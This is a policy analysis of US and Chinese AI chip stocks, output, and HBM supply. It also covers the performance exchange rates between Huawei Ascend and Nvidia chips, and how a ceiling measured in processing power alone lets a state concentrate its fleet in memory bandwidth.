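If both countries filled an equal TPP ceiling with their newest chips, China's fleet would have far more memory. The 1.58 billion TPP ceiling from the earlier example would allow China 197,500 of its 950DT chips, with 28 million GB of memory in total, and the United States about 11,300 Rubins, with a little over 3 million GB. This assumes China could make or buy enough chips to fill its ceiling.

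### How many chips each country has

By Epoch AI's count, the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total (about 14 million), up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million, of which almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) were its own TPUs.

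*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a figure of about 16 million for American cloud providers as a group. These figures measure ownership, and American companies also own chips in other countries.

China's stock is much less certain. ChinaTalk's count, in H100-equivalents by processing power, has four parts.

| Where the chips came from | Central estimate | 90% range |
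|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 H100-equivalents of the Chinese-designed total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supplied the rest. ChinaTalk's count includes chips that have since burned out, so the number still working is lower.

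A second article in ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its known models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. The first writer thinks the match suggests that the estimates may be on the right track, but claims only to be right within a factor of ten. The second warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

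Other evidence fits the estimate of about 1.8 million for the stock inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher estimate for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. A reader's comment under the first ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, but the comment does not give the precision.

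AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the American lead between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. With 14 million American H100-equivalents, the lead is about 8 to 1 if China's total includes only chips in China, and about 5 to 1 if it also includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Yearly output and the supply of HBM

The American lead is larger in new chips than in existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, up from 4.5 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, the 2026 totals are about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

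Nvidia's 2026 output alone would exceed the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. If the five big American companies received 71% of that output, matching their share of the existing stock, their fleet would more than double within the year.

Nvidia's chips are American mainly in the sense that an American company designs and sells them. Nvidia has customers worldwide, and its chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and on memory makers such as SK Hynix in South Korea. Its accounts support the scale of the estimate, with reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

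Outside estimates of Chinese output have differed widely. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascends in 2025, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put all Chinese production in 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone.

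Much of the gap comes from Huawei's 950PR chip, which does not need HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei includes 750,000 of these chips, which add about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, the estimate would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS relied partly on a forecast that HBM would limit Chinese production.

The rest of Epoch AI's estimate shows how little HBM China makes. It includes 430,000 of the 910C, with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 chips, all 950DTs, would use Chinese HBM.

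In December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of smuggled memory, which it calls speculative, is weak because it is inferred from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

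Domestic supply depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using these figures, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028.

Even so, if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the figure would be 3.2%. In a deliberately extreme scenario where Huawei also smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output in H100-equivalents would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

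China as a whole is short of HBM, even though its chips have plenty of memory for their computing power. The shortage limits how many chips China can make, and for several years it would probably keep China from reaching any ceiling high enough that the United States would not have to cut its fleet.

Huawei's bottleneck may then shift from memory supply towards its weak processors. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will pair nine times as much processing power with each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Nvidia is short of memory too. It first planned 1 TB per chip for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, but has reportedly considered as little as 192 GB.

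### What Washington allows and Beijing admits

Imports could change these numbers faster than Chinese factories can. The January 2026 rule made it possible to sell chips in the H200's class to China, up to half of each product's American shipments. The next day, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Because chips for China must pass through an American laboratory for testing, the tariff works as an export fee. CNAS found that only two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, fall under both measures.

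The cap is based on all past American purchases of a chip. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and that American customers had bought 85% of them, which would allow China 850,000. Adding the MI325X brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. If Washington also approved every other chip that the rule allows, the total could reach 2.3 million. CNAS said 900,000 was more than twice China's expected domestic output for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese output is higher, and by that estimate 900,000 would be about as much as Huawei will make in the year. CNAS also warned that the administration could change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

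So far, Beijing has been the tighter constraint. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. In July, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Beijing would let leading firms buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000, if they explained how many they wanted and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity and thought self-sufficiency was still the goal. A week later, Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported an American commerce official's testimony that very few H200s had arrived.

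By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data centre revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In November, Nvidia told investors to assume no data centre revenue from China in the following quarter.

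AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, describes about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Together they have two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year and as much memory as about a million H100s. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by late October, three times the price a year earlier, so Chinese firms want more H200s than Beijing lets in.

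ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with American export limits. It uses 84 GB of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would still be at least 150,000 cards.

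### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres or having clusters built for them overseas. ChinaTalk estimates this overseas capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents, which would make it the largest single part of China's computing power. The largest cluster is in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle operates it for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. These sites hold some of the newest Nvidia chips, which Chinese firms cannot legally import.

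The estimate is also the weakest of the four. ChinaTalk's simulation includes a multiplier for undetected clusters. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives no central figure, only bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud providers do not publish how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

The distance to Beijing should matter little for large training runs on these chips, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips can support such runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas are the bigger obstacle. The rented chips mostly belong to foreign companies and sit on foreign soil, so the treaty's counting rules would have to assign them to China, to their owners or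 to the country where they sit.

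## When many weaker chips equal fewer stronger ones

Any ceiling that adds different chips together sets an exchange rate, the number of weaker chips that count as one stronger chip. Under a ceiling in TPP, the rate is the stronger chip's TPP divided by the weaker chip's. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000 and Huawei's 950DT has 8,000, so one B300 would count as 6.75 Huawei chips. An American fleet of 1 million B300s would use the same allowance as a Chinese fleet of 6.75 million 950DTs.

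Whether the two fleets could do the same work depends on the work. For any one job, the working rate is

exchange rate = output per second of one stronger chip ÷ output per second of one weaker chip

If the stronger chip generates 3,000 tokens a second and the weaker one 1,000, three weaker chips can replace one stronger chip for that job. A treaty that counts more than three weaker chips as equal to one stronger chip then favours the country with the weaker chips, and one that counts fewer than three favours the country with the stronger ones.

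### The roofline rule

A chip running a model does arithmetic and fetches numbers from memory at the same time, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Engineers express this as the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak processing speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

On a graph, the rule looks like a roof, with a slope where memory sets the limit and a flat top where the processor does. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines a job's arithmetic intensity as its number of operations per byte, and a chip's machine balance as its peak speed divided by its bandwidth. If a job's intensity is lower than the chip's balance, the processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

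Huawei's two Ascend 950 chips show the effect because they have the same processor but different memory. Each can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 950DT reads 4 TB a second from memory, and the 950PR reads 1.6 TB.

Suppose a model has 40 GB of weights at 8 bits each and uses all of them for every token. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read the full 40 GB, which takes at least 10 milliseconds on the 950DT and 25 on the 950PR. The arithmetic takes only 0.08 milliseconds on either chip, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 80 billion operations per token. For this job one 950DT is therefore worth 2.5 of the 950PR, although a TPP ceiling would count the two chips as equal.

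Reading a prompt is different because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass over the weights. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip still reads the 40 GB only once but does 640 trillion operations, which take 640 milliseconds on either chip. The memory traffic takes 10 or 25 milliseconds and happens during the computation, so it adds no time. Both chips read the prompt equally fast, so the exchange rate is 1.

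Under the rule, writing one user's answer takes 2 operations per byte and reading the prompt takes 16,000, while the two chips have balances of 250 and 625. Real models can differ from these figures. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when reading.

The exchange rate also depends on the number of users, because a batch shares each pass over the weights while the arithmetic grows with every user. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the shared pass to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. In the example, the processor becomes the limit at 125 users on the 950DT and at about 310 on the 950PR. Above about 310 users, the two chips generate text at the same speed, so the exchange rate for the same model falls from 2.5 down to 1 as the service gets busier.

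The example leaves out the running record of each conversation, which users cannot share. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) includes it in a formula for the shortest possible step:

shortest step = (bytes of weights + bytes of conversation records) ÷ memory bandwidth

With 10 GB of records, the 950DT's step lengthens from 10 to 12.5 milliseconds. So in long conversations, memory remains the limit even for large batches. Prompts have exceptions too. In the simulations in *SPAD* (2025), memory bandwidth mattered more for very long prompts and for very short ones of around 64 tokens, where the chip reuses each weight less.

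### Running models on Ascend chips

The best evidence on working rates comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, because it runs the same model on both countries' chips and has tuned its software for each. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek also published performance figures for the 950DT and an unnamed competitor. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, inferred from the software's hardware requirements that the competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, which belong to the same Blackwell generation as the B300.

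DeepSeek published its detailed test results as charts, without tables of numbers. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on a Chinese technology site, gives figures for the 950DT and the B200 read off those charts. In the text-generation tests, both sides used 64 chips, the same model settings and a context of about 130,000 tokens.

| Users per chip | 950DT (tokens/s per chip) | B200 (tokens/s per chip) | 950DTs per B200 |
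|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 2.8 |

The makers rate the B200 at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the 950DT at 804 trillion, a ratio of 5.6. (Huawei originally announced 1,000 trillion for the 950DT, which would make the ratio 4.5.) The B200 has about twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. As the roofline rule predicts, the exchange rate rises with the number of users, because the B200's extra processing power is useful only when there is enough arithmetic to do.

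The rule does not explain the top of the table. With few users, both chips should be waiting for memory and the B200 should be about twice as fast, but it is only 7% faster. Something else must be limiting its speed, such as traffic between chips or the time the software takes to prepare each step. 钛媒体 credits Huawei's near-parity here to DeepSeek's software, which reduces the amount of data that has to move.

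Few services would run at eight users per chip, since each answer would be very expensive. DeepSeek's live users each receive about 138 tokens a second, which on the charts is closest to the speed at 64 users per chip, where the rate is 2.1. The figure of 64 users is an inference, because DeepSeek does not publish how many users share a chip and its live prompts are shorter than those in the test.

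In the charts, one B200 read prompts about as fast as 2.7 of the 950DT, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the amount of text per chip quadrupled. The 950DT read 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second, and the B200 read 79,500 to 87,500. In live service, the 950DT read 26,000 tokens a second and the B200 read 78,000, a ratio of 3 to 1, according to 大G看科技 (2026), *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. The live figures cover two hours, one type of machine and one model, according to the same article.

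The rate should be constant when processing power sets the limit, but the rule predicts a rate near 5.6. The B200 evidently reaches a smaller share of its rated speed than the 950 does, partly because DeepSeek spreads the work of reading prompts over as few chips as their memory allows. This leaves some of the B200's processing power idle but reduces traffic and delays. The gap is also smaller than predicted on a single chip. When reading prompts, DeepSeek's routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, runs 3.2 times as fast on the B200 as on the 950, according to figures 赵 quotes.

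中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a financial site's summary of the release, gives similar figures, with the 950DT at 33% of the competitor's speed in reading and 42% in writing. DeepSeek also calculated that, at its off-peak prices, the 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour and the competitor 318.1, so across its whole mix of work about 2.7 950DTs earn as much as one competitor chip.

The processors did not compute most of the tokens in that mix. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the system had already processed 97.2% of the prompt tokens, so it reused the stored results. Including these, each 950DT handled about 930,000 prompt tokens a second, 36 times the number it computed. A country's capacity to serve users therefore depends partly on ordinary storage, which a ceiling on accelerators would not count.

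### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's racks

Huawei's results for its previous chip, the 910C, are older and harder to interpret. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, ran DeepSeek-R1 on the company's 384-chip system. They compared their results with others' published figures for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China with slower links.

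In its normal configuration, each 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second, compared with 6,288 for an H100 running SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, compared with 2,172 for the H100. By both measures the H100 was about 1.1 times as fast, a little below the 1.27 ratio of their TPPs. The H100 tests used different batch sizes and looser time limits, so a difference of 10% either way means little.

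Speed requirements changed the output more than the choice of chip did. The 1,943 figure was measured with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, the system had to cut its batch from 96 users per chip to 8, and output fell to 538 tokens a second. A later Huawei report, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), describes reaching 2,400 tokens a second per chip at 50 milliseconds by giving separate groups of chips different parts of the model to run.

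Nobody appears to have tested CloudMatrix and Nvidia's 72-chip racks side by side. The closest comparable Nvidia figure comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists 2,494,310 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300 chips (four racks), or about 8,660 per chip, which is 3.6 times Huawei's 2,400 per chip. At these rates, a full CloudMatrix would generate about 920,000 tokens a second and one GB300 rack about 620,000. Huawei's system would therefore generate about 50% more tokens, using more than five times as many chips.

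The comparison probably favors Nvidia. MLPerf's "offline" test sets no limit on how long each user waits, and Nvidia's software had several more months of tuning. But Huawei's figure leaves out the chips that process the prompts, which favors Huawei. Even so, the ratio of 3.6 falls between the ratios of 3.2 and 4.3 that the chips' TPPs imply at 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

Changing the model can shift the exchange rate as much as changing the chip. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says its M4 model writes 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). That would be an exchange rate of 1, but it compares different models. MiniMax's founder described a redesign around scarce computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*,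 in the state-run Global Times). M4's attention uses only about 0.2% of the data, and the system keeps some of its working data on solid-state drives. The same design would presumably run faster on a GB300, so the claim shows how well a developer can adapt to weak chips, not that the chips are equal.

Most developers also lack DeepSeek's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study from July, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, another popular serving program, only partly matched the features of the Nvidia version, and that the gaps varied from release to release. By October, Shan and Patel (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, considered Huawei's ecosystem already mature, with DeepSeek's engineers building on strong foundations. They also found many variants of the 950 on the market, with different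 numbers of processor cores and amounts of memory, so two chips with the same name may have different exchange rates.

### Training

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. The chips process many tokens together, as they do when a model reads a prompt, so processing power matters more than it does when the model writes. But the chips must combine their results at every step, so the whole group can go no faster than its slowest chip.

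Weaker chips make training harder to split up. If three of them replace one stronger chip, the developer has to divide the same model among three times as many chips, and more of the traffic runs over links that are slower than the connections inside a chip. Huawei expects its planned 8,192-chip system to train 17 times as fast as its 384-chip predecessor, according to 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026). The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each would train at about 80% of the speed of a 910C, the chip in the older system. The newer chip has 64% of the 910C's TPP, so on Huawei's numbers its better memory and links more than offset any loss from the larger group. These are Huawei's projections, not results from a training run.

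Larger clusters also break down more often. Suppose each chip fails once in five years and each failure costs 15 minutes while the run restarts from its last saved copy. A cluster of 10,000 chips would fail every 4.4 hours and spend about 95% of its time on useful work. A cluster of 30,000 would fail every 1.5 hours and spend about 85%. A working rate of 3 before failures would rise to at least 3.3. Real failure rates for Ascend clusters are not public. Software that replaces a broken chip without stopping the run would reduce the loss.

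Weaker chips also need more electricity for the same TPP, which raises the cost of a large fleet but does not change the exchange rate.

### Models trained on Ascend chips

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes a family of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion weights, trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to thousands of them. This matters for the exchange rate because poor scaling would make each additional weak chip worth less than the one before.

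China Telecom's next report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), covers a model with 285 billion weights that its engineers pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. By TPP, that cluster equals about 6,500 H100s. The engineers found the 910C strong at large matrix multiplications but weaker at the smaller calculations between them and in memory bandwidth, so they designed the model to suit it. Using 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones raised training speed by about 10%. Spreading the model across chips without splitting it into successive stages added another 16%. These gains come from one model on one type of chip, but they suggest that designing a model for weak chips can lower the exchange rate, while moving an existing model over unchanged may lead to a higher one.

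Post-training, which refines a model after pre-training, has also been done on Huawei's chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers the same kind of work on the DeepSeek-V4 family.

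News coverage of these runs was cautious. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had done well at running models but were struggling with the far more complex work of training them. Twelve days later, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), in the same newspaper, listed five models trained on Chinese chips and reported that a growing number of labs were trying to move earlier stages of training onto them.

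DeepSeek may provide the most demanding test so far. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises a Chinese newspaper report that the company plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. Until DeepSeek publishes results, most of the evidence on pre-training comes from a state-owned telecom company and from Huawei. Developers also have little reason to report abandoned runs, so the small number of publicly known failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

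### Training across distant sites

A country with many weak chips may not be able to put them all in one place, because land or power is limited or because it bought them a few thousand at a time. The working rate then also depends on whether separate sites can train one model together.

Suppose two sites train a model with 285 billion weights, the size of China Telecom's. At 16 bits each, one full set of adjustments takes up 570 GB, which would take about 46 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sites that exchange adjustments after every step would spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead takes 100 steps on its own before they merge results, the exchange adds less than 5% to the time. But the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the sites may need more steps to reach the same quality.

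Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected progress in methods like these to let many data centres act as one. They thought groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, particularly if a treaty banned such runs and a government wanted to hide one. They were judging what might become possible and did not quantify the loss of efficiency.

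Running a model takes much less traffic than training one, as another of their proposals shows. It would link 128 chips to each other at high speed but give the group a very slow connection to everything else, enough for text but not for training. If each chip wrote 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, the group would send out about 5 MB a second. At that speed, one exchange of 570 GB would take more than 30 hours.

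Reinforcement learning suits scattered fleets better than pre-training does. In this form of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts can take up most of the chips' time, and it requires little communication between sites beyond returning the text and occasionally receiving new weights. China Telecom's engineers already generate attempts and update weights asynchronously on separate groups of chips. A country could use its weaker chips to generate attempts and keep its best ones for the updates.

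### Exchange rates for the B200 and the 950DT

The two kinds of work in reinforcement learning have different exchange rates, and the overall rate is their average, weighted by how the stronger chip divides its time:

rate for the whole job = (share of time writing × rate for writing) + (share of time updating × rate for updating)

Suppose a B200 would spend 80% of its time writing and the rest updating. If the rates are 2.1 for writing and 3 for updating, the rate for the whole job is about 2.3. If they are 2.8 and 5.6, it is about 3.4.

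No public test appears to compare the two chips in pre-training. The table uses the rate for reading prompts as a lower bound, since that work involves similar arithmetic to pre-training. The upper bound is the ratio of the chips' rated processing speeds, which would apply if the B200 came as close to its rated speed as the 950DT does. Slow links or frequent failures could push the rate above that bound.

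| Work | 950DTs that replace one B200 | Measured or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 to 6 | Inferred | Rate for reading prompts; ratio of rated speeds |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 to 3.5 | Inferred | Weighted average, assuming 80% of the time goes on writing |
| Prompt reading | 2.7 to 3 | Measured | DeepSeek's tests and live service |
| Text generation | 1.1 to 2.8 | Measured | DeepSeek's tests, with 8 to 256 users per chip |

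The measured figures rely on points that one writer read off DeepSeek's charts. Those for the live service also rely on the inference that the unnamed competing chip is a B200 or a close relative. The measurements come from DeepSeek, which has spent months adapting its software to Huawei's chips, so a less skilled developer would probably need more 950DTs for each B200.

A TPP ceiling would count one B200 as 4.5 to 5.6 of Huawei's 950DT chips for every kind of work, which favors the side with Huawei's chips too much in both measured rows. This bias would probably be larger with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which have 17.5 times the 950DT's TPP but only 5.5 times its memory bandwidth. Under the roofline rule, one Rubin chip should replace about 5.5 of the 950DT chips when each serves a few users and up to 17.5 when both are fully loaded, though nobody has yet published a test of that pair.

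## How one ceiling lets a fleet concentrate in one dimension

Huawei's 950DT does well under a TPP ceiling because the ceiling doesn't count its memory. A state with freedom to mix can replace its chips at any time, as long as the total stays within the ceiling, so it can deliberately look for the chips that offer the most of whatever the ceiling leaves out. Concentration means using most of an allowance for one capability that the ceiling measures badly.

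### Three invented chips

This example uses three made-up chips with round numbers. Chip S is strong, chip W is weak, and chip M has a slow processor but fast memory. The ceiling is 1,000 units of processing.

| Chip | Processing | Memory bandwidth | Chips that fill the ceiling | Bandwidth of that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| W | 4 | 1.5 | 250 | 375 |
| M | 2 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

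All three fleets count as 1,000, so the treaty treats them as equal.

Suppose that at signing one state has 100 S and the other has 250 W. The state with S has 2.7 times as much bandwidth and might well think the clause harmless. The other state then starts replacing each W chip with two M chips. Each swap removes 1.5 units of bandwidth and adds 20. When the state has replaced a tenth of its original fleet, its bandwidth has more than doubled, to 837.5. Halfway through it has about 2,690, and at the end it has 5,000, about thirteen times what it started with. The counted total stays at 1,000 throughout, so an inspector who checked it daily would find no violation.

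A clause that looks harmless at signing therefore permits every mix that either side could build later. Kissinger made much the same point to Ford's National Security Council in October 1974, according to minutes held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. He said an equal total with no other limits "would let each side design its own forces", and that either side could add throw-weight or MIRVs if it wanted. Schlesinger estimated that the Soviets could reach 15,000 warheads with the throw-weight they already had.

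The state with S chips could make the same move. Swapping all 100 for 500 M would raise its bandwidth fivefold.

### Changing the unit

If the ceiling is 1,000 units of bandwidth instead, the ranking reverses. It allows 100 S chips with 1,000 units of processing, about 667 W chips with 2,667, or 100 M chips with 200. The W fleet has the most processing because each W chip uses so little bandwidth that many more of them fit under the ceiling.

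Weak chips do not always have poor memory, though. A fourth invented chip, R, has 4 units of processing and 5 of bandwidth. Under the original ceiling on processing, a side could have 250 R with 1,250 units of bandwidth, a quarter more than the side with S. Under the ceiling on bandwidth, it could have 200 R with 800 units of processing, less than the side with S.

The outcome depends only on each chip's ratio of bandwidth to processing, which is 0.375 for W, 1 for S, 1.25 for R and 5 for M:

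bandwidth under a processing ceiling = ceiling × ratio

processing under a bandwidth ceiling = ceiling ÷ ratio

Neither formula includes a chip's strength, but strength affects how many chips a state needs, and so how much it spends on buildings, power and links.

### The same sums with real chips

Nvidia's H20 is close to chip M, with about 15% of the H200's processing power and about 80% of its memory bandwidth. The table below repeats both calculations for real chips. The first ceiling is the 1.58 billion TPP used earlier, which allows 100,000 H100s. The second is the combined memory bandwidth of those H100s, 335 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) a second, based on the 3,350 GB/s per chip listed in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026).

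| Chip | Chips under 1.58 billion TPP | Bandwidth of that fleet (PB/s) | Processing of a fleet with 335 PB/s (billion TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 669,000 | 2,680 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT | 197,500 | 790 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia H200 | 100,000 | 490 | 1.08 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 335 | 1.58 |
| Ascend 950PR | 197,500 | 316 | 1.68 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 11,300 | 249 | 2.13 |
| Nvidia B300 | 29,300 | 234 | 2.26 |

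A state that filled the first ceiling with 950PRs and then replaced them all with H20s would have 8.5 times as much bandwidth. Replacing them with 950DTs instead would give it 2.5 times as much without changing the counted total, because the two Huawei chips use the same processor.

Nvidia designed the H20 around the American limit of October 2023. By 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that Nvidia had samples and would begin mass production within a month. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* describes the H20 as a cut-down Hopper chip with 96 GB of memory and 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth, and says Nvidia began taking orders in February.

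IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which urged Washington to stop the sales, says the H20 runs models 20% faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that this lead applies at low batch sizes, when each chip serves few users. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, which accounts for nearly all of the lead. With enough users to keep the processors busy, the H20 should fall far behind.

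Chip designers also have commercial reasons to build chips like M. When a model writes text, a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) proposes stacking memory directly on the processor and running the processor slowly to keep it cool, since writing text needs little arithmetic. Such a chip would have a much higher ratio of bandwidth to processing than any chip in the table, except perhaps the H20.

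Mainstream chips have moved the other way. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, processing power grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But the American market had no cap on processing power during those years. A TPP ceiling would make processing power scarce and leave bandwidth unrestricted, roughly the situation Nvidia faced when it designed the H20.

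### Many copies of a model

A memory-heavy fleet is good at running many copies of a model at once, because memory usually limits text generation. How many more copies it can run depends on how much processing each copy needs. In the invented units, suppose each copy needs 1 unit of bandwidth and some amount of processing.

| Processing each copy needs | Copies on 100 S | Copies on 250 W | Copies on 500 M |
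|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 375 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 375 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

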